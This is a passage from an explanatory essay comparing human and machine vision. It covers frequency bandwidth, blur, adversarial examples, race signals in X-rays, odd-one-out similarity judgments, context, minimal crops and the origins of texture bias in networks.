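The human bandwidth was 1.00 octave, in line with earlier results for letters and striped patterns. The networks' bandwidths ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Subramanian and colleagues summarise this as two to four times the human width, but the ResNet-50's bandwidth was almost six times as wide. The centres of the seven bands span only six octaves, so noise almost anywhere in that range disturbed the ResNet-50.

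The human figure of 1.00 isn't precise to two decimal places, because it comes from a curve fitted to seven points and the volunteers did the task online. But all 76 networks had more than twice the human bandwidth, and I doubt measurement error could explain a gap that large.

It is harder to tell how the noise affects a network. It might hurt the network by hiding detail that it needs, or by adding patterns that were absent from its training images. Subramanian and colleagues note that, in people, removing frequencies from an image gives different results from covering them with noise.

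Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks, and bandwidth, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51%. This is a correlation, and it does not hold for adversarial training, which raises ResNet-50's shape bias on cue-conflict images but widened its band the more of it the network had received. A network can therefore become more like people on one measure and less like them on the other. Most of the 76 networks are from 2021 or earlier, and none is a vision-language model that answers questions.

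### Blurring what the model receives

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested newer models and removed frequencies instead of adding noise. Their main model was OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a vision transformer trained on about two billion captioned images. They left its weights unchanged and blurred only the test images, which came from a benchmark of 17 experiments in which people had seen each picture for 200 milliseconds. The pictures include photographs with noise or inverted colours, silhouettes, sketches and the cue-conflict images.

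The team measured whether the model and people fail on the same images. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will agree by luck on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images, counting the ones that both get wrong. Error consistency removes this luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two observers agree on 80% of images, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

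| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Imagen, in the last row, is an image generator from Google. In 2023 Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos used it as a classifier and found it the most human-like model so far. They suggested that learning to generate images, or the noise used in that training, might be the reason. Wolff and colleagues point instead to Imagen's shrinking of every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing, which removes all waves above 32 cycles per image. When they shrank OpenCLIP's images to the same size, OpenCLIP overtook Imagen on error consistency and came close on shape bias, without any generative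 training. An older ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80 from blur alone. So generative training isn't necessary for human-like scores, but it may still contribute to Imagen's, since the team altered only other models' input.

Shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96 because the blur removed much of the texture that had been competing with shape. The model itself was the same, so it had not become better at recognizing shape. Part of the gain in error consistency also comes from lower accuracy. A model that never fails can't fail on the same images as people, so κ tends to peak where the model is about as accurate as they are. Blur raised both scores for almost every model tested.

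The blur had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. A blur of width σ multiplies the strength of a wave with k cycles across a picture N pixels wide by exp(−2π²σ²k² / N²). On a picture 224 pixels wide, that leaves about 62% of a wave with 14 cycles, 15% of one with 28 and less than a tenth of a percent of one with 56. OpenCLIP still lost only six percentage points of accuracy. It uses fine detail when available but seldom needs it to name everyday objects.

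This is hard to reconcile with a single human band, because people in the masking experiment relied most on roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image, which this blur almost entirely removes. Viewing time probably explains part of the difference. The volunteers in the masking experiment could look for as long as they liked. At 200 milliseconds, people are much more sensitive to coarse patterns than to fine ones, and a filter built from measurements of human contrast sensitivity worked about as well as the blur (κ = 0.365). Image size also matters. The benchmark pictures took up only three degrees of the visual field, while somebody who zooms in on the bakery photograph can count the woman's eyelashes. Detail described as unused by people is therefore often unused only at a glance.

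### Tiny changes that add up

Some patterns stay invisible however long a person looks. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to alter a model's output while people notice little or nothing. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained how such a change can work with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If x is the image, w the weights and η the change, the new output is

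w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η.

If no input may change by more than ε, the most damaging change is to add ε to every input with a positive weight and subtract ε from every input with a negative weight. All n changes then push the output in the same direction, and the total shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let each input, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by 2/255, or two steps of the usual 256. The shift is

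(2/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 11.8.

If the output is the log-odds that the picture shows a cat, a shift of that size can take it from −5.9 to +5.9, raising the probability from 0.3% to 99.7%. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts the output by only ε × m × √n, or about 0.03, because most of the pushes cancel out when their signs are random. This is why heavy camera noise rarely causes a network to misclassify a photograph, while a much fainter computed pattern can.

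For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient to find whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the model's error, then shifted every pixel by ε in that direction. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step in an ordinary image file, changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph. Training on such images reduced the error rate on perturbed handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise left it at 86% or more.

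*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the main assumption of the linear account but found that real networks are distinctly non-linear even within a small change of the input. The sum still shows why many tiny changes are dangerous when they all push the same way, but it doesn't explain why the weights take the values they do.

### Predictive patterns that look like noise

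Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the weights follow patterns that really do predict the label. Suppose the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature f is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if this average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. The weighted sum above could be useful without being robust. If it averaged +3 for cats and −3 for dogs, it would sort ordinary photographs well, but a shift of 11.8 would reverse the answer. Training rewards a network for predicting correctly, so it doesn't favour ears and tails over a faint pattern that predicts just as well.

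Their key experiment tested whether such patterns are enough to learn from. They took each training image, picked another category at random, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network put it in that category, and relabelled it to match. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now have the label "cat", and the only link between image and label was the faint perturbation. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, it got 63.3% right, where guessing would give 10%. On a simplified version of ImageNet it got 87.9%.

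A second version of the experiment guards against the possibility that the perturbations had added faint but visible cat features to each dog. It assigns labels by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, gets the label "horse". A network that learned from the visible dogs would call ordinary dogs horses and do worse than guessing. The trained network still got 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the second. The basic result holds up well, but Crawford and colleagues also used small images and a ResNet-50, so their repeat is weak evidence about today's largest models.

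Not every perturbation works like this, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether a perturbation aimed at the original also affected the copies. A perturbation that doesn't affect them probably exploits a quirk of one set of weights. With changes of up to 3/255, about 40% of the successful perturbations had little effect on the copies, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. When the team designed perturbations to fool only the original, networks trained on them scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing gives. Slight rotations, crops and colour shifts often undid these perturbations, restoring the correct label about 86% of the time, while ordinary perturbations survived the same changes 95% of the time. The difference matters for cloaks because they have to work on recognition systems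 their makers may never have seen.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that the patterns are generally informative. They trained networks on images that contained only non-robust features, using ordinary training with labels and three methods that don't use labels. In the worst case among the four methods, networks trained on robust features kept 79% of the accuracy they would have had with normal CIFAR-10 images, compared with 31% for non-robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That seems right as far as it goes, but they extracted the features from networks trained with labels, which favours that kind of training, and the features are still informative to the systems that can use them.

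A rival explanation concerns how networks store what they learn. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that a network packs more features into its internal lists of numbers than the lists have room for, so the features overlap and a small change to one disturbs others. They found that adversarial training reduces this overlap. The two explanations may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack in. In a synthetic dataset where the non-robust features were known in advance, the network dropped exactly those features. Gorton and Lewis say that the field has no consensus on the mechanism, and that still seems accurate.

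### A signal in X-rays that radiologists cannot see

The relabelling experiment is artificial, but networks can also extract information from unaltered medical images that experts can't. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. The team treats race as a social category, not a biological one. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

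A network can learn information about race without being trained to predict it. In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, the team trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and replaced only its final layer with one that predicts race. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86, so what the network had learned for diagnosis already included information about race.

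Gichoya and colleagues then filtered the X-rays and trained networks on the results to find where in the image the signal was. Low-pass filtering seriously reduced performance only once the images were badly degraded. With high-pass filtering, performance stayed high even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. One ninth of the image was usually enough for a network to do almost as well as with the whole. These tests show that the information exists at many frequencies and in many places, but not which of it a network uses when it has the full image.

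It is less clear what the signal consists of. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, diagnoses at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build 0.65, all far below the networks. The AUC was 0.75 when the team trained on data with equal disease distribution, which fits this pattern less well. Staff might also have taken pictures differently for patients of different races. Gichoya and colleagues found that prediction held up within a single hospital and a single type of equipment, but the settings and the patient's position can vary even on one machine.

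Later work has given more weight to such explanations. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) also found that mitigating this influence reduces underdiagnosis bias. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays of White and Asian patients using a newer vision transformer and attributed the prediction of race largely to non-biological confounders. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound, networks predicted age and sex well at other hospitals, but not race. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a study of heart MRI, found the signal mostly outside the heart, in fat under the skin and in image artefacts.

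Networks can still use this signal, but cropping the images may be a partial remedy. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) found that cropping chest X-rays to a box around the lungs reduced the networks' use of race as a shortcut while maintaining diagnostic performance. The researchers could weaken the signal without seeing it, but they needed a network to measure whether it was still there.

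## How people use meaning and context

People interpret photographs using knowledge that is not in the pixels, such as what a bakery sells. How much they rely on this knowledge is harder to measure than how much they rely on texture, because no filter removes meaning from a picture. Researchers have instead asked people which objects belong together, or put objects in places where they don't belong.

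### Picking the odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. The choice also shows which two the person finds most alike. The task avoids ratings, which are hard to compare because one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 4. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cat, a dog and a candelabra, where the answer is obvious, and of a knife, a table and a candelabra, where it isn't. Because people often disagree, even a perfect model could match only about 67% of individual answers.

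The largest collection of answers uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 objects. That many objects make about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, and the 4.7 million judgments in the collection cover less than half a percent of them. To fill in the rest, researchers fit a model that gives each object a list of numbers, none below zero. Each position in the list stands for some property, and the number is how strongly the object has it. The similarity of objects i and j is

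S(i, j) = Σ w(i, d) × w(j, d),

where w(i, d) is object i's number for property d and the sum runs over all properties. The probability that people find i and j the closest pair, which makes k the odd one out, is

exp(S(i, j)) / [exp(S(i, j)) + exp(S(i, k)) + exp(S(j, k))].

Suppose there are only three properties: animal, metal and dining room. The cat has 2 for animal, the dog 1.5 and the candelabra 0. The cat and dog then have a similarity of 3 and the other two pairs have 0, so the model predicts that 91% of people will pick the candelabra as the odd one out. In a second set, the knife has 1.5 for metal, the table has 1.5 for dining room and the candelabra has 1 for each. The candelabra is equally similar to the knife and the table, so the model predicts that 45% of people will pick the table, 45% the knife and 10% the candelabra.

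The model learns the properties from people's choices. It starts with random numbers in 150 positions, and training adjusts them to make those choices more probable. A penalty pushes most of the numbers to zero, since an object usually has only a few notable properties, and the software drops positions that matter for too few objects. The remaining positions are the dimensions, and researchers name each one by looking at the objects that score highest on it.

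### Sixty-eight dimensions and seventy

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted one such model to the 4.7 million human judgments and another to VGG-16, the convolutional network that had a low shape bias on the cue-conflict images. VGG-16 can't answer a question about three pictures, so the team worked out its choices from the 4,096 numbers that its second-to-last layer produces for each picture. For each set of three, they multiplied each pair's lists of numbers position by position, added up the products, and treated the pair with the highest total as the most alike. They did this for 20 million sets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the same objects. The model fitted to the human judgments had 68 dimensions, and the one fitted to VGG-16's choices had 70.

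Both lists include dimensions that describe what a thing is, such as food, and others that describe how it looks, such as roundness or greenness. Two raters sorted every dimension into mainly visual, mainly semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or from a network. They rated most of the human dimensions as semantic and only a few as mixed, while they rated a larger share of the network's as visual or mixed. They rated five human dimensions and six of VGG-16's as unclear.

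The same tendency appeared when the team removed one dimension at a time from each model and recalculated the choice probabilities for 10 million sets of three. The dimension that mattered most to a choice tended to be semantic for people and visual or mixed for the network, and the two often made the same choice for different reasons.

Human and network dimensions differed even when they seemed to mean the same thing. One network dimension seemed to stand for animals, but some animals scored very low on it, while cages and mesh scored high. Perhaps photographs of animals often include cages, and training on labels did little to make the network separate the two. Across all objects, the correlation between human and network similarities was 0.55.

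Mahner and colleagues also had the raters sort dimensions from ResNet-50, DenseNet, a ResNet-50 trained without labels, and CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. All four showed the same visual tendency as VGG-16, though it was weaker in CLIP. However, none of the five networks is newer than 2021, and none is a vision-language model that answers questions.

Two members of the laboratory made the ratings. They agreed on 82% of dimensions, and a third person settled the rest. To check the ratings, the team tried to predict each dimension from lists of numbers that a program had learned for the objects' names from text alone. The dimensions rated semantic were easier to predict, which supports the labels. But the team found a very similar semantic bias in people and networks by this measure, and the check left out the mixed dimensions. There is good evidence that people and these networks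 differ, but the size of the difference depends on a few people's judgment of what counts as visual.

In the earlier study by Muttenthaler and Dippel's team, dimensions of meaning for food and animals were easy to recover from networks' internal numbers, but those for sports and royal objects were not. A crown and a throne, for example, share little texture or shape, and people group them because they know about kings.

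### A lizard among the fruit

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, studied how the difference between human and machine vision depends on how broad the categories are. Google DeepMind (2025), where several of them worked, gives the example of a system that can identify hundreds of car models but misses what a car has in common with an aeroplane.

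Researchers made a new odd-one-out dataset, Levels, from ImageNet photographs. In the broad sets, the three pictures come from three different categories. In the fine sets, all three come from the same category, and in the boundary sets, two come from one category and the third from another. Five of the 473 volunteers judged each set. To measure human agreement, the team held out one person's answer, compared it with the majority answer of the other four, and averaged over all people and sets.

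| | Broad | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B, standard training | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| ViT-B, copying a teacher without human answers | 56.2% | 57.0% | 91.7% |
| ViT-B after AligNet | 67.7% | 60.0% | 94.0% |
| DINOv2, standard training | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| DINOv2 after AligNet | 68.6% | 62.2% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
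| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.0% | 58.8% | 89.2% |

The figures, from Muttenthaler and colleagues, are the percentages of sets on which a model matched the majority of people. Random guessing would match 33.3%. ViT-B, a common vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, did barely better than guessing on the broad sets but about as well as people on the boundary sets. It had learned which pictures share a label without learning much about how the categories relate. Its lists of numbers for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

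The human score of 61.9% comes from comparing one person's answers with the majority's. One person sometimes gives an unusual answer, so a model that always gave the typical answer would score higher, as several did after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning method, AligNet, starts with a teacher, a large model called SigLIP that had learned from images with text. The team fitted a linear transformation to the teacher's lists, x′ = Wx + b, so that its choices came closer to the human answers on THINGS. This raised its score there from 44.2% to 61.7%. They then grouped the ImageNet photographs into clusters using the transformed lists. They drew 10 million sets of three, always two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded how probable the teacher found each pair as the closest. Finally, they trained other models, the students, to give the same probabilities, by reducing

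loss = Σ p × ln(p / q),

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the three pairs. If the teacher gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and the student gives a third to each, the loss is 0.46. It falls to zero when they match. A second penalty kept the student's weights close to their old values, so that it wouldn't forget what it already knew.

After being trained to imitate people, the models represented lizards as more similar to other animals and less similar to fruit. They also became better at unrelated tasks. In tests of four models on ten collections of photographs, the models got better at learning a category from a single labelled example in 32 of 40 cases. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that networks tend to get wrong, rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

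Only part of ViT-B's improvement came from the human answers. Copying the teacher without the human adjustment raised ViT-B's score on the broad sets from 36.1% to 56.2%, and the adjustment added another 11.5 points. For DINOv2, the vision transformer trained without labels, copying the unadjusted teacher lowered the score from 57.4% to 49.4%, so the adjustment was essential.

Another control experiment kept the models' weights fixed and fitted only a linear transformation to the THINGS answers. This raised a smaller SigLIP from 46.9% to 68.2% on the broad sets and DINOv2 from 57.4% to 66.1%, but ViT-B only from 36.1% to 41.0%. SigLIP and DINOv2 apparently already had most of the information needed to group things as people do, but gave it too little emphasis. A low score on the odd-one-out task therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the information.

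The two Gemini models, vision-language models from Google, received the three pictures one after another, with instructions similar to those given to people, and had to answer before explaining. Muttenthaler and colleagues call them especially weak on the broad sets, which is true compared with the fine-tuned models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's 61.3% is within one percentage point of the agreement between people, so the team's data hardly show that it groups things unusually.

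### Objects in fitting places

Context can affect recognition within a fraction of a second. *Statistics of high-level scene context*, a review of research on objects and scenes, describes five rules that Irving Biederman and colleagues thought objects in a normal scene must follow. An object should rest on something, not occupy the same space as another object, be likely to appear in that scene, be in a likely position, and be a plausible size. People were slower and less accurate at recognising objects that broke one of these rules, and did worse still when an object broke several.

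*The role of contextual materials in object recognition* mentions a weakness of early experiments of this kind, which used line drawings and a choice between fixed answers. Someone who sees a street for an instant and must say whether it contained a fire hydrant can sensibly guess "yes" without having seen one. Later experiments asked people to type the object's name instead. *The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes* describes one in which a colour picture was visible for only 80 milliseconds before a mask replaced it. Objects in fitting scenes still had an advantage, though not all the evidence supports this.

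Asking people to type an object's name doesn't rule out guessing, since someone who sees a boxy blur in a kitchen may just type "microwave". This hardly matters for privacy, because a viewer who correctly guesses what is under the blur has still learned it.

Context has its strongest effects on objects that are hard to see. According to *How context changes the neural basis of perception and language*, people can readily recognise some objects in a scene that they could not recognise when shown alone. *The Neural Basis of Visual Search in Scene Context* reports that, in brain recordings, the response to such a degraded object becomes more like the response to a clear one from around 300 milliseconds. Objects also help people recognise scenes. In *Objects sharpen visual scene representations*, Brandman and Peelen (2023) blurred photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes until people could hardly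 tell the two apart. Adding an object made it easy.

Blurring part of a photograph removes less information than it seems to, because viewers can use the rest of the picture to infer some of what was blurred. People also recognise familiar faces through blur, partly from memory.

Networks also use context, sometimes too much. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) gives the example of a picture of a cow in the ocean, which can fool them. Its experiments measured how well people recognised an object when one aspect of its surroundings changed, such as their amount, their sharpness or whether they fitted the object. The paper also describes a network with one stream for the centre of gaze and another for the periphery, which came close to human accuracy across many of the tasks. Current vision-language models can also infer things from the surroundings, such as where somebody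 is.

### The smallest recognisable crop

Minimal images test the opposite situation, where nearly all the surroundings are gone. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, searched for the smallest piece of a photograph that people could still recognise. They started with a recognisable crop and made versions of it that were slightly smaller or less sharp. If people still recognised one of these versions, the search continued from there. It ended at a minimal recognisable configuration, a crop that people could recognise when they could recognise none of its reduced versions.

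Recognition drops sharply when a minimal crop, the smallest that people can still recognise, is reduced slightly. If 90% of people recognise the minimal crop and 20% recognise the reduced version, the recognition gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The average human gap was 0.71. *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images*, a follow-up from 2017, found that people could also name several parts inside a minimal crop. A tiny change that makes the object unrecognisable seems to make its parts unrecognisable too, which suggests that people work out the whole and the parts together.

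On the same crops, the computer vision models of the time had an average gap of 0.14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that the models lacked. But *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) argues that the comparison was unfair, because the crops were at the edge of recognition for people but not for the models. It also describes a study by Sanjana Srivastava, Guy Ben-Yosef and Xavier Boix that used crops chosen by machine and found a moderately large gap for a network and a small one for people.

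To make the conditions equal, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* ran a search like Ullman's on the BagNet with 33-pixel patches, using the network's own answers to decide which crops to keep. The network's average gap was 0.99. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, also found sharp drops with a different specialised network. Sudden drops therefore occur in machine vision too, but the minimal crops differ between humans and networks.

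The figure of 0.99 overstates how similar the two collapses are. The human gap is a difference between shares of people, while the BagNet's is a difference between the probabilities that a single network assigns. In one example, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002. Any network that nearly always assigns its answer a probability close to 1 will have a gap close to 1 where its answer changes.

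A more recent study, *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, ran a similar search on networks trained on sketches, which have little texture. The features the networks needed still covered at most 4% to 5% of the image. Cropping a photograph to hide an object from people may therefore not hide it from a network, or vice versa.

### Comparing is slower than recognising

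The odd-one-out data show that people compare objects largely by meaning. But comparing three objects is a different task from recognising one, so these data aren't enough to support the claim, which writers sometimes make, that people reason semantically while machines match appearances. In the Levels experiment, the median answer took 2.0 seconds for the boundary sets, 3.1 for the fine ones and 3.3 for the broad ones. In the cue-conflict experiment, people saw each picture for 0.2 seconds.

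Mahner and colleagues leave open whether people use a similarly visual strategy for rapid recognition. An experiment by Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner, described by Muttenthaler and Dippel's team, gives some reason to think they might. Activity in human visual cortex, like the internal numbers of networks, could be used to identify an odd one out from another category but not to distinguish a natural picture from a scrambled synthetic one. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, found that a high-level visual area of the brain predicted people's similarity judgments better than early visual areas did, but did not fully account for them. Some of the meaning in these judgments probably enters after recognition.

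*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the judgments concern meaning. In the study, 63 people judged the similarity of 100 photographs of scenes and, separately, of 100 sentences describing them. The two sets of judgments converged, although sentences have no colour or texture.

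People go by appearance, however, when they compare materials. *Core dimensions of human material perception* collected 1.8 million judgments on sets of three photographs of materials. A model of these judgments needed 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive". The human preference for meaning therefore depends partly on showing people whole objects with familiar names. Shown a close-up of the woman's scarf, most people would probably go by its colour and ribbing.

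Knowledge can also mislead people. Gagne and MacEvoy (2014), in *Do Simultaneously Viewed Objects Influence Scene Recognition Individually or as Groups?*, showed people brief views of scenes with pairs of objects, and people were worse at naming the scene when the objects didn't belong there. A familiar setting can similarly make a wrong answer seem obvious. For example, people may assume that a woman outside a bakery has bread in her paper bag when she is carrying shoes.

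## Why the difference arises and how far it has closed

Researchers have attributed the gap between human and machine vision to differences in what children and neural networks have to learn, which images they learn from, how they are built and what they see first. Experiments support some of these explanations much better than others.

### Labels that are easy to predict

Training rewards only correct labels, so a network that can identify a cat by its striped fur gains little by also learning how the head, back and tail fit together. Researchers call a pattern like the fur a shortcut. It works on the training pictures and test pictures from the same source, but it can fail elsewhere. ImageNet may be especially rich in shortcuts based on texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) point to its many dog breeds,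 which are so similar in shape that a network needs the coat to tell them apart.

This explanation assumes that the networks could have learned shape if the labels had required it. To check, Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with two possible answers, only one of which was labeled. Some of the images were Navon figures, in which small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H built from S's. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

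The team also froze networks already trained on ImageNet and trained a simple classifier on their internal activations. Using AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifier identified the shape in a cue-conflict image 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. AlexNet itself mostly classified these images by texture. Its convolutional layers contained information about shape, but its last layers lost some of it and gave the rest little weight.

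If learning from labels causes the preference for texture, a different task should change it. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, tested this while keeping the architecture and the photographs the same. They trained 11 networks on different mixtures of two tasks:

objective = α × c × G + (1 − α) × D,

where D rewards a network for predicting labels, G rewards it for assigning a high probability to real photographs, and c keeps the two on a similar scale. At α = 0 the network learns only labels. As α increased, shape bias rose steadily to nearly 0.7. The team's explanation is that a patch of fur can be enough to predict a label, while a whole picture is probable only if its parts fit together. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The networks also worked on compressed versions of the photographs, which may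 have lost some fine texture, though this was equally true at every α.

Hermann and colleagues also tried tasks without labels. A ResNet-50 trained to predict how far a picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% after ordinary training with labels. SimCLR, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same picture, gave 37.0%. But SimCLR alters its training pictures heavily, and training with labels on pictures altered the same way gave 40.4%. For SimCLR, the alterations therefore seem to have mattered more than the task.

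### Cropping, blurring and recolouring the training pictures

Each time a photograph is used in training, the standard method cuts out a new random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the picture and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. A photograph of a cat may become a close-up of its flank, still labelled "cat". Hermann and colleagues suspected that this makes shape an unreliable cue, so they retrained four architectures with crops from the centre instead. Shape bias rose in all four, from 19.5% to 28.4% for ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% for AlexNet, but ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

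They then altered the pictures in ways closer to the natural variation people see. Each row of this table adds one change to the row above.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy, photographs | Accuracy, sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
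| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + changes to more of the pictures | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The figures are from Hermann and colleagues. The share of shape answers more than tripled, so the rise is not just the loss of texture that Kim and colleagues warn about. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches improved less. It rose by almost six points when the team distorted the colours and by only two or three more after that, while shape bias went from 26% to 62%. The later gain was mostly in which cue the network followed when shape and texture disagreed, and it hardly helped the network recognise an object from lines alone.

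### Small filters and pooling

The architectural explanation starts from the design of convolutional networks. Their filters cover only a few pixels, and they discard positions by pooling. ResNet-50's last pooling step replaces each filter's responses with their average,

pooled(i) = (1/N) × Σ F(i, k),

where F(i, k) is the response of filter i at position k and N is the number of positions. If one filter responds to cats' ears, its average is the same whether the ear is on the head or next to the tail. Hermann and colleagues could recover shape from ResNet-50's internal numbers less well after this step than before it.

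Kayyam argues that the bias is therefore structural and that more data or better augmentation will not remove it. The toy experiment with striped squares and dotted circles, which had 5,000 training images, was meant to show this. It had four test conditions: the original pairing of shape and texture, the opposite pairing, texture filling the whole image, and shape with a neutral surface. Kayyam trained four kinds of network ten times each for every condition: a convolutional network, a "sparse" convolutional network that suppresses most of its local responses, a vision transformer, and a multilayer perceptron, which connects every pixel to every unit and has no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels.

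All four scored almost perfectly on the original pairing and favoured texture in the other tests. The sparse network did considerably better than the ordinary one when the cues disagreed and when only shape was available. But this advantage disappeared on textured versions of two standard image collections, of handwritten digits and clothing.

These results don't fit the architectural explanation well. The perceptron has no small filters, yet it also did better with texture than with shape. Stripes and dots may simply have been the easier cue. Kayyam's *Position* makes a stronger point in its abstract, that apparent shape bias often reflects local fragments of contour. This agrees with the results on visual anagrams.

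Other experiments found only small effects of architecture. Hermann and colleagues replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention over a small neighbourhood, and shape bias fell from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system had shape biases of 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%, within or close to the usual range for convolutional networks.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared the effects of data and architecture using error consistency (κ), which measures whether two observers fail on the same images. If networks mostly learn the shortcuts in their data, two different architectures trained on the same images should make similar mistakes, and one architecture trained on two very different datasets should make different ones. The team found evidence for both predictions.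 ResNet-50's mistakes were also more like those of a vision transformer than those of the BagNet with 9-pixel patches. Architecture clearly matters when it limits a network to tiny patches, but a more flexible design doesn't stop a network from using the same shortcuts.

The best recent evidence for architecture as a cause of the difference comes from a study of texture. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared the convolutional network VGG-19 with three vision transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and an image generator called iGPT. The study used 5,640 photographs of textures and three synthetic versions of each, ranging from simple black and white squares to a version that kept most of the colour and pattern. For each model, it tested whether images that were close neighbours in one version were also neighbours in another. On a scale where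 1 means that one version predicts the other's neighbours, CLIP scored at least 0.9 between the photographs and the two more detailed synthetic versions, while VGG-19 scored about 0.1.

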